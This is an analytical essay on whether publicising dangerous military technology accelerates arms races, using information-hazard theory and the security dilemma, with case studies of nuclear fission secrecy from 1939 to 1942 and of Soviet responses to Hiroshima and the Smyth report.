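# Does public discussion of destabilising military technology speed up arms races?

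## The question, the terms and how a past case can test it

An arms race is a contest in which states build up weapons because they fear what their rivals have or will soon have. Governments follow each other's work through spies and satellites, and by reading scientific papers, newspapers, parliamentary speeches and academic strategy journals, so people who write about military technology can face a dilemma. Suppose an analyst works out that a new kind of sensor could find the submarines a country relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack. If she publishes, the threatened country can look for a remedy and diplomats can try for a ban, but the rival's defence ministry can also read the article and order the sensor. If she keeps quiet, the ministry may still think of the sensor on its own, and the threatened country will have lost the warning her article would have given.

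Aird and Aldred decided passage by passage what to publish in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, a 2023 survey supported by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It runs to about 23,000 words and covers seventeen kinds of development, from radiological weapons to space planes. They cut part of what they had written, left out some technologies entirely, asked reviewers how hazardous particular sections were, and offered to share the missing notes with readers who would find them useful. Nobody outside a weapons laboratory can tell whether the cuts withheld anything the laboratory didn't already know.

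### What publicity might do

Some people think publicity speeds up arms races because a rival that had not thought of a weapon, or had thought little of it, starts work after reading about it. Others think a well-resourced state would have found the idea anyway through its own scientists and planners, so it learns nothing important from public discussion. Publicity may also slow arms races, since legislators, campaigners and negotiators can only oppose a weapon they have heard of.

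*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes an argument over a single experiment in which versions of all these views came up. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some critics thought the 2001 paper only endangered the public. Another group at the same institution thought the result could have been predicted, though they concluded from this that nobody should have done the experiment. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

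Lewis and colleagues argue that people can share an easily found idea widely if the likely misusers are a few highly capable ones, since those misusers probably have it already or soon will. But if the likely misusers are many and unskilled, most of them might never think of even an obvious idea on their own. A great power with weapons laboratories plainly belongs with the capable few, and this is the best general argument that such states would have found the idea anyway. However, a state that was able to think of a weapon may have spent its effort elsewhere, or may have the idea on file without any minister having read it.

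### Information hazards

The vocabulary for these risks comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific technical detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without technical detail. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from making an already known idea more prominent.

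Bostrom uses the idea of an attention hazard to reject a common defence of publication, that an idea already in print can do no further harm. An adversary must search through a vast number of ways to do damage, and anyone who points to a few especially potent ones shortens the search. If a country talks constantly about defending itself against viruses, its enemy may conclude that viruses are a better choice than chemicals or explosives. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* extends the argument to citations, on the ground that each link to a public hazard helps to put dangerous technical details within everyone's reach. That concern is about individuals who could do mass harm, and it applies only partly to states, because a ministry with a research staff can find the details without the citation.

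Keeping quiet has risks too. "Clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire," Bostrom writes, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Even without a ban, a rival scientist who sees that papers on a subject have stopped appearing may infer that the work has become secret. Secrecy can also mislead the people who keep it. In 2013 researchers who believed they had found a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues recount that when the researchers shared the organism with other laboratories, those laboratories' results contradicted the claim.

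Keeping a discovery secret also requires the agreement of everyone who knows about it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* opens with a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Leo Szilard faced a similar problem in 1939 when he tried to persuade fellow physicists to hold back their papers on uranium.

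Those who would have to enforce secrecy are not neutral judges of it either. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders get their status from access to classified information, so it is no surprise if they see publication as a danger. Kantrowitz also argued that a country which practises openness on its own, at least in peacetime, ends up militarily stronger. Bostrom reports this argument without endorsing it, and he sees a different problem for a state far ahead of its rivals. If it can keep only about one generation of weapons beyond theirs secret, then developing new generations faster does not increase its lead and brings both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive.

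Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A newspaper report that exaggerates a weapon can alarm a rival as much as an accurate one, so a historian has to check whether each disclosure was correct. A hazard is also a risk, which may never lead to harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. By the same reasoning, a disclosure that did no damage may still have been a bad decision at the time. Bostrom says he does not try to find out how common or serious such harms are. Finding that out requires looking at what rivals actually did.

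### Racing and the security dilemma

Here, a state is racing when it starts, enlarges or speeds up a weapons effort because of what it believes a rival has or will have. An outsider can observe the effort in four steps: a study, in which a few people examine whether the weapon is feasible and worth having; a funded programme, with a budget, a staff and an order to produce something; a test of the weapon or its critical parts; and deployment with the armed forces.

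Scholars of nuclear proliferation already count in stages like these. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States checked a forecasting model against a dataset by Singh and Way, which sorts countries into not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. It helps to separate the stages because many states stop early. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts some 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Fourteen of the 31 never got past exploring. If a state commissions a study after a foreign publication, that is weak evidence of a race, since studies cost little and most states with a competent general staff commission them on many subjects.

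The security dilemma explains why a state might respond to a rival that means it no harm. The term goes back to John Herz in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* In the classic treatment, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) starts from the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain thought the fleet could only be meant for use against it, which was half correct, and overlooked how its own fleet looked to Germany. Each side's precautions give the other a reason to take more. This is how states with fundamentally compatible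 goals can still end up in competition and at war, as Glaser (1997) summarises the argument in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*.

Jervis gives two reasons to think that words alone can start this process. The first comes from the Stag Hunt, a game taken from Rousseau in which hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them doubt him, and everyone becomes more likely to go for the rabbit. An article about a rival's intentions could have the same effect without any technical content. The second is that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. The strongest drive is the fear of being exploited. A state can wait and see if it could survive a rival's lead, but not if it thinks the lead would be fatal, so claims that a weapon will be decisive are the most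 likely to provoke a response.

Leaders can also fail to consider the peaceful outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain alone, Russia alone or both built a line, and concluded in favour of building. It omitted the possibility that neither would build.

### Measuring the advance

To tell the three positions apart one needs a quantity on which they disagree. The advance is the time by which a disclosure brought a rival's programme forward:

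advance = the date the rival would have begun without the disclosure − the date it did begin

The advance is positive and large enough to matter if publicity speeds racing, and near zero if the rival would have found the idea anyway. It is negative if publicity slows racing, because the rival began later than it otherwise would have. Opponents of a weapon often have more influence on their own government than on a foreign one, so the same subtraction also applies to the country where the disclosure appeared.

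An invented case shows the difficulty. A scientist in country A publishes an article on a new warhead in January 2000. Country B funds a programme for the same warhead in January 2002. B's archives later show that one of its army laboratories asked for money for such a warhead in 1999 and the ministry refused. From this, a historian makes three guesses about what B would have done without the article.

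| Without the article, B begins when | Probability | Start date | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the laboratory asks again and the ministry agrees | 50% | January 2002 | 0 years |
| B's spies report a test in A | 30% | January 2005 | 3 years |
| A deploys the warhead | 20% | January 2010 | 8 years |

The average advance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.5 years, but the most likely advance is zero and the longest possible is eight years. We know from the archive when B began, so all the uncertainty in the result comes from the date on which B would otherwise have begun. If the real start were also uncertain by a year either way, the range would widen to between minus one and nine years. Nobody can observe when B would otherwise have begun, so a historian who reports the advance as one confident number is relying on a guess without saying so. If B might never have begun at all, there is no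 date to subtract from, and it is better to give the chance of "never" separately than to include it in an average.

The advance can also differ from step to step. An article may prompt a study within weeks but bring deployment no closer, if a shortage of enriched uranium is what holds the rival back. If the rival already has a funded programme, the advance in funding is zero, and the question is whether the test or the deployment came sooner. The advance also leaves out any benefit to the defender. Three years' advance for the attacker may be worth accepting if the same article gave the defender five years to prepare.

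### What counts as evidence

The most direct evidence is a decision-maker citing the publication, and it is strongest when a private document from the time gives the publication as a reason for spending money. If the minister in country B wrote in his diary that the article had changed his mind, the historian might cut the chance that the laboratory would have succeeded on its own from 50% to 20% and raise the chances of the other two possibilities to 50% and 30%. The average advance would then rise to 3.9 years. A public speech is much weaker evidence. Officials who already want a weapon have every reason to cite a foreign article when asking the treasury for money, and a ministry that learnt of the rival's work from a spy may prefer to quote the newspaper. The absence of a citation is only weak evidence that the publication had no effect, since leaders seldom write down what they have read.

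Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can prove one. The disclosure cannot have started a programme that began before it. If the programme began afterwards, the disclosure may have been the whole cause or had no effect. In country B, for example, both the article and a laboratory's stubbornness came before the decision, so the order of events doesn't show how much either contributed.

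Evidence of an earlier programme, or even an earlier proposal, shows that the rival already had the idea, which weakens any claim of an idea hazard. An attention hazard is still possible. Country B's ministry had rejected the warhead in 1999, and an article published abroad is the sort of thing that leads a ministry to reconsider a rejected proposal. The project's money, staff and priority before and after publication then matter more than the date of the first memorandum.

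The closest thing to a control group is a set of states that reached the same idea through their own research, without publicity. If several did so within two or three years of each other, it is hard to believe that publicity would have sped up any state of similar means by a decade. The comparison is imperfect because states differ in what they need as well as in what they can think of, and a state may discover a weapon and decide not to build it.

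Historians also tend to study disclosures that were followed by some government action. An alarming article that every foreign ministry ignored leaves no programme to trace and few papers in the archive, so the famous cases probably make publicity look more powerful than it usually is. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, because a programme that a publication did set off may still be classified.

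## Uranium fission, 1939–1942: physicists try to stop publication

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, could split uranium. The splitting, or fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each fission also released enough neutrons to split more uranium, the process would continue as a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or possibly a bomb. So in early 1939 physicists wanted to know how many neutrons, if any, each fission released.

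Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed his campaign for secrecy from the physicists' private papers and from interviews. Szilard patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the reaction he then had in mind was unworkable. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent and considered secrecy foreign to science. By the time physicists found a workable reaction, Szilard had already developed his argument for secrecy, but he had little credibility.

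### Letters and cables

Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if you may die of it. In the typescript *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

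At about this time a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram from Paris by mistake, and Szilard learnt that it read "Joliot's experiments secret". He took this to mean that Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, was already looking for neutrons from fission. He was right that Joliot's group was working on the problem, but the telegram was poor evidence for it. Weart could not establish what the telegram was about, and Joliot had not begun any fission experiments when its addressee left Paris.

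Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that some physicists in New York feared fission might release neutrons and lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He didn't ask Joliot to do anything yet. The letter was meant to explain a cable he would send if the Americans agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was working on fission but not mentioning secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, waited some weeks, received no cable and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

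Two teams at Columbia, one of them Szilard's, had found the same thing independently that month. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because they would know his results and he wouldn't know theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department,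 who took some weeks to decide.

Meanwhile Szilard's friends worked out a more careful scheme. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, so that each author could prove he was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could make a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along. A group in Washington under Merle Tuve, which had also detected neutrons, promised to withhold further papers. The editor of the *Physical Review* knew of the plan, but Szilard still needed the French to agree.

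### Why the French refused

The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, but they thought an atomic bomb would take tons of natural uranium and was unlikely to be built for many years. They were right that such a bomb wasn't feasible. They expected industrial power from uranium much sooner, and they needed to publish first to raise money for it. Joliot also believed in scientific openness on principle. The French found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two Central European refugees on the fringe of the Columbia department. They also didn't think that manuscripts circulating around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, where they assumed physicists understood chain reactions anyway.

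A news agency's mistake made agreement harder. In February the American agency Science Service had reported that Tuve's group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These neutrons emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. In March the agency wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of this earlier work. The French almost certainly saw the report, and they told Weisskopf that his proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard cabled back that the Washington result was harmless and that Tuve's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that his "opinion is to publish now". The American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal to a letter that an American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement.

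Pegram then decided that the Columbia papers should appear too. Szilard recalled that this was partly because Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber there knew the results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success", and it may have come that close to an agreement. The physicists' behaviour resembles Jervis's Stag Hunt, since each group was inclined to publish as soon as it doubted the others, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have removed the doubt. It is less certain that an agreement would have kept Germany from learning for long how many neutrons fission releases. The experiment needed a strong source of radioactivity and some ingenuity, so only a few laboratories were likely to do it, but three teams had managed it within about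 a month.

### The note of 22 April

On 7 April Joliot's group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on 22 April. Columbia's figure of two had left the matter in doubt. The accepted value is about 2.5, so the most influential disclosure of 1939 gave physicists a more alarming number than the true one.

Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education and, independently, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart is more cautious about the Soviet Union, where he says the French work "may also" have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium. He cites a Soviet biography of Kurchatov.

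The note is the clearest case in this episode of a publication followed by approaches to governments. *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims too much in crediting Joliot with causing several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart writes only of officially supported research into nuclear energy, and the decisions to build a bomb came later and followed from private documents. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traced the British decision to a 1940 memorandum in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018). Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, argued in the memorandum that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. A government committee, known as MAUD, checked the argument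 and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible, and Churchill decided to go ahead. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that the same report was the real turning point in the United States. The American uranium committee of 1939, which followed Albert Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, had financed only modest experiments.

The French note of April 1939 brought forward Germany's official study by somewhere between a few weeks and about six months, or by as much as a year only if German laboratories would otherwise have been unusually slow. Two German groups wrote to two ministries about the note at the same time, which suggests that several people there were ready to act and needed little prompting. German physicists already knew from *Nature* that fission released neutrons. Without the French note, the Columbia papers,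 which the *Physical Review* printed on 15 April with a lower figure for neutrons per fission, would probably have had the same effect within weeks. If the pact had held and neither the note nor the papers had appeared, German physicists might have measured the number themselves that summer. Failing that, they would have gone to the army with whatever they had when war broke out in September. The range for Britain is about the same, and for the Soviet Union the advance could well be zero.

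These numbers are judgements about events that happened only once. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's development for lessons about other technologies, cautions that the process was complex and partly random and might not turn out the same way twice. The numbers also apply only to the first step, the study. Germany decided in 1942 not to go ahead with a bomb, so there is no German weapon to bring forward.

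### What the Americans held back in 1940

Once the war began, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States and the Soviet Union, both still neutral, continued. Szilard suggested to the American uranium committee that young physicists who gave up publishing be paid extra to compensate, but the committee did almost nothing.

In February 1940 Szilard tried another approach. He sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations suggesting that a reactor, a device in which a chain reaction runs under control, would probably work with uranium and graphite, and he asked the editor not to print it yet. Einstein then wrote that the paper would appear in due course if the government wasn't interested. This led the committee to meet again in late April, and it asked Szilard to hold the paper back. An admiral attending as an observer suggested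 that the physicists might censor themselves. Szilard had used the threat of publication to push his own government into action, even though he very much wanted to keep the paper from the Germans.

Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor they were planning needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, while absorbing hardly any of them. Graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, turned out to absorb very few. When Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram had second thoughts and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

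In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, which would itself undergo fission. Turner hadn't realised that this pointed to the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, which implied that there was an official effort when there was hardly any, and persuaded him to delay publication. Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted. They hadn't seen any connection with fission, and nobody had thought to warn them because they were working on new elements.

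Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who already had a solution. Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a body of American scientists, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee circulated the papers by post, let the harmless ones through and held back the rest. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit had complete control over American fission papers, without any law or government order. Smyth calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and congratulates the scientists on their complete cooperation.

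Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed a year earlier partly because he worked through editors, who could stop a paper without persuading each laboratory. Both men offered authors much the same protection of priority. The fall of France mattered at least as much. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. By June 1940 the main French group, the rival whose refusal had defeated Szilard's attempt, could no longer publish from Paris.

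Wellerstein thinks Szilard's campaign mattered mainly for what grew out of it. Physicists learnt to submit papers for security review, civilian defence agencies took over the review system, and the army later added its own secrecy. The people who set up the review system expected it to be temporary.

Withholding Turner's paper probably made little difference. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed in a July 1940 report that a reactor could produce a new fissile element. That December, Cockcroft suggested in a letter to a British colleague in Washington that plutonium was worth investigating. The delay to either Britain or Germany was at most a few months. McMillan and Abelson's letter, which was published, gave rivals experimental evidence for one step in an argument that some of them were about to make theoretically anyway.

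### Did the missing carbon figure mislead Germany?

German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it was too high for a reactor, a result Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported in January 1941. After that the Germans relied on heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough to run a reactor. Weart's boldest claim is that if Fermi and Anderson's value had been in print, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

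The dates support him up to a point. The American result came first, so if it had been published, Bothe would have seen a figure that contradicted his own and had a strong reason to suspect his graphite. The figure is a strong example of a data hazard, because it was a single number from a difficult experiment and Fermi was among the best experimentalists in the world. But the silence only left the German error uncorrected, and German physicists could have corrected it themselves. The historian Mark Walker has argued that some did. In his account, German Army Ordnance learnt from other measurements that impurities were to blame, but still preferred heavy water from Norway because very pure graphite would have cost too much. If he is right, the army would have learnt nothing new from the published figure.

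In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Holloway stresses a different set of German failings, none of which had to do with publication in the *Physical Review*. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, never worked out clearly how much material a bomb would need. When the armaments minister Albert Speer asked him in 1942 how much money he wanted, Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Historians disagree about why. Some think Heisenberg hid what he knew, others that he was careless with numbers, and Holloway describes a position in between, that he never made the effort because he wasn't eager for a bomb. The scientists were also divided among themselves, and probably only about 1,000 people worked on the project.

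Weart's best reply would be that the failings were connected, since a physicist with a working reactor would have had more to show Speer and might have asked for more. But the Germans would have needed a graphite reactor by the middle of 1942, and Fermi, who had the correct figure from the start, did not get his running in Chicago until that December.

Suppose there was an even chance that German physicists would have trusted the American carbon figure over their own, and a one in four chance that the army would then have paid for enough pure graphite. On these rough assumptions, the chance that publication would have put Germany on the graphite route is 0.5 × 0.25, or one in eight. Germany might then have had a reactor in 1943 or 1944, whereas in fact it had none when the war ended. A bomb would have taken longer. The Americans needed until July 1945 to go from the carbon measurement to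 their first test, and spent about $2 billion. If the Germans had read the figure in the summer of 1940 and matched the American pace at every step, they would have tested a bomb in July 1945, about two months after Germany surrendered.

So there is perhaps a one-in-eight chance that withholding the figure denied Germany a wartime reactor, and it almost certainly didn't deny Germany a usable bomb. The reactor estimate rests on two guesses that are easy to dispute, and doubling both would raise it to one in two. The conclusion about the bomb is firmer because it rests on the American timetable. MIRI similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

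Nobody at Columbia could have known this in 1940, and keeping quiet was an easy precaution for them. But it may have hindered their friends in Britain. The French physicists who escaped there were committed to heavy water, and the British adopted the same approach, though Fermi and Anderson's result could have led them to a different moderator.

### Flerov reads the silence

Soviet physicists were well placed to use what the West published. A paper by Peierls on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive reaction, prompted Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton to write a series of papers on chain reactions from 1939 to 1941. They reached the same general conclusion as the secret Birmingham memorandum, that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium. Peierls wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish. His paper was a data hazard that did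 what a cautious author would fear, but it had no practical effect because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and nearly all Soviet nuclear research stopped before the key result had appeared.

According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which draws on Holloway's research, Soviet researchers learnt that the American and German programmes were steadily advancing only from a 1940 *New York Times* article, "Vast Power Source in Atomic Energy Opened by Science". The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission that same year. The article may have contributed to that decision, but the news of steady American progress was misleading. By the spring of 1940 the army and navy had given American physicists $6,000 for materials, and Szilard complained that nobody in the United States had done any chain-reaction experiments between June 1939 and April 1940.

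The Soviet government, unlike its scientists, showed little interest. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise military work on uranium, noting that the case rested on recent research papers, "most of them published abroad" (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The government took no decision.

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Flerov wanted to resume the work after the invasion, but he failed to persuade his fellow physicists or the officials he approached. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own research programme.

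His inference was correct, and Breit's committee had supplied some of the evidence for it. But it wasn't the only thing emptying the journals. Smyth notes that so many American physicists went into war work of one kind or another that the flow of papers to the committee dwindled almost to nothing. Flerov would have found thin journals in 1942 even if no one had censored them, though a few harmless papers on fission might have made him less sure. (German officials also drew a conclusion from Allied silence during the war, about nerve agents, and were wrong.)

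Stalin's intelligence service already knew much more than Flerov did. A spy in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and the MAUD report reached Moscow the next month. Holloway gives two reasons why the Soviet Union did not act on this intelligence. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years was no help. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the British had planted the report, because the information was too good.

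That suspicion is the best reason to think Flerov's letter mattered. Beria couldn't rule out that a spy was passing on a fabrication, but the British would have found it hard to fake the absence of fission papers from American journals. Nobody seems to have used the letter to check the spy reports, however. In Holloway's account, the doubts were overcome by information about German work on a bomb that reached Stalin by another route. The physicist Abram Ioffe then drafted a detailed directive, which Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. It ordered the Academy to resume research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. A 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books finds it unclear whether Flerov's letter by itself would have made a difference. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits the Kremlin's new interest to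 the secret reports and doesn't mention Flerov in its summary.

Without the letter, the directive would most likely have come in the same month. If the letter did help draw Stalin's attention to uranium, it brought the decision forward by at most about half a year, from the spring of 1943, after the battle of Stalingrad. This range is based on the five months between the letter and the directive, and on the lack of any known document linking them. The effect on the first Soviet bomb was smaller still, since the project remained little more than laboratory work until Stalin made it a crash programme after Hiroshima. Kurchatov, whom Stalin put in charge, first saw the MAUD report in the autumn of 1942. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that very good physicists had clearly written the report.

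## Atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945–1979: what official disclosure gave away

In May 1945 the Soviet uranium project employed at most about a thousand people. Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 for Kurchatov's laboratory. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on Soviet nuclear weapons, 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium in East Germany. Holloway gives these figures in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview and says the rapid growth began after the American bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

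Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb works. On 12 August 1945 the American government released Smyth's history of the project, which described the general methods that had succeeded. The Soviet Union got technical detail, such as measurements and design information, mostly from spies. Censorship could have stopped only Smyth's book, but nobody can judge the book's effect without knowing what the Soviet Union had already learned from Hiroshima and the spies.

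### What Hiroshima changed

The historian Michael Gordin pointed out in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that Soviet scientists began with an advantage the Americans had lacked, because Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb could be built. The Americans didn't know this until about 1943.

Stalin's spies had already told him most of this. They reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and Stalin apparently received the report just before he met Truman and Churchill at Potsdam. Yet Carnegie Corporation says that Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov still felt no urgency, which a KGB officer attributed to Beria's doubts. At Potsdam Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then talked of speeding up the Soviet project, but Holloway guesses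 that Hiroshima still shocked him.

On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. The decree set up a special committee of nine people, two of them scientists, and a directorate to manage the new plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and ruined the European part of the country.

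The Soviet government had known for almost four years that British scientists thought a bomb feasible, but it sped up its own programme only after seeing one used. In this report's terms, Hiroshima was an attention hazard more than an idea hazard. If the Americans had tested the bomb and kept it secret, the spies would have reported the test, and Stalin might have given the same order within months. If Beria had gone on doubting his spies, it might have taken a year or two longer. Hiroshima also made recruitment easier. According to Gordin, Soviet physicists felt no moral difficulty about the work because they thought the Americans had already made the moral decision for everyone.

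It is harder to say whether more openness would have slowed the race. Bohr wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, and the committee advising Truman eventually recommended something similar. When Truman mentioned a new weapon to Stalin, he avoided the word "atomic". Stalin knew what he meant, and Gordin thinks the evasion made him more suspicious. Holloway sympathised with Bohr when he began his book on the Soviet bomb but had changed his mind by the end. He now thinks that a frank statement might have left less bitterness, but that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and might have taken the statement as a threat. In September 1945 some of Truman's cabinet proposed sharing the basic science. Gordin doubts this would have helped, since the Soviet Union already had the science and Stalin would have looked for a trick.

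### The Smyth report

Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that civilian scientists wanted an official account so that citizens would have the facts, while the army wanted one to fix the limits of what anyone could say. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, tried to protect technical details but not the big picture, which he thought foreigners would soon work out from newspapers. His critics replied that the big picture was more useful, because anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. In Bostrom's terms, Groves guarded against data hazards and accepted idea hazards. According to Gordin, the rule was to release only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years.

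In his preface, Smyth warned that secrecy had affected both the details and the general emphasis of his report. He still disclosed a good deal, including that the Columbia measurements of 1940 had shown carbon to absorb appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had thought, which made it a promising moderator. Pegram had asked Fermi not to publish this finding. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* reports that successive printings of Smyth's report sold out and that it was translated into French, German, Japanese, Russian and other languages. Smyth paid a $2 copyright fee himself so that anyone could reproduce the text.

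Soviet officials had the Smyth report translated, printed in large numbers and distributed widely. Gordin says it showed them how many plants they would need and the order of the main processes, and gave them a basic manual for factory workers. Soviet officials also drew conclusions from what it left out. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had a copy for two nights in a labour camp. Soon afterwards the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, a fellow prisoner, invited him to address a scientific society in their Moscow prison, and he lectured on the report from memory.

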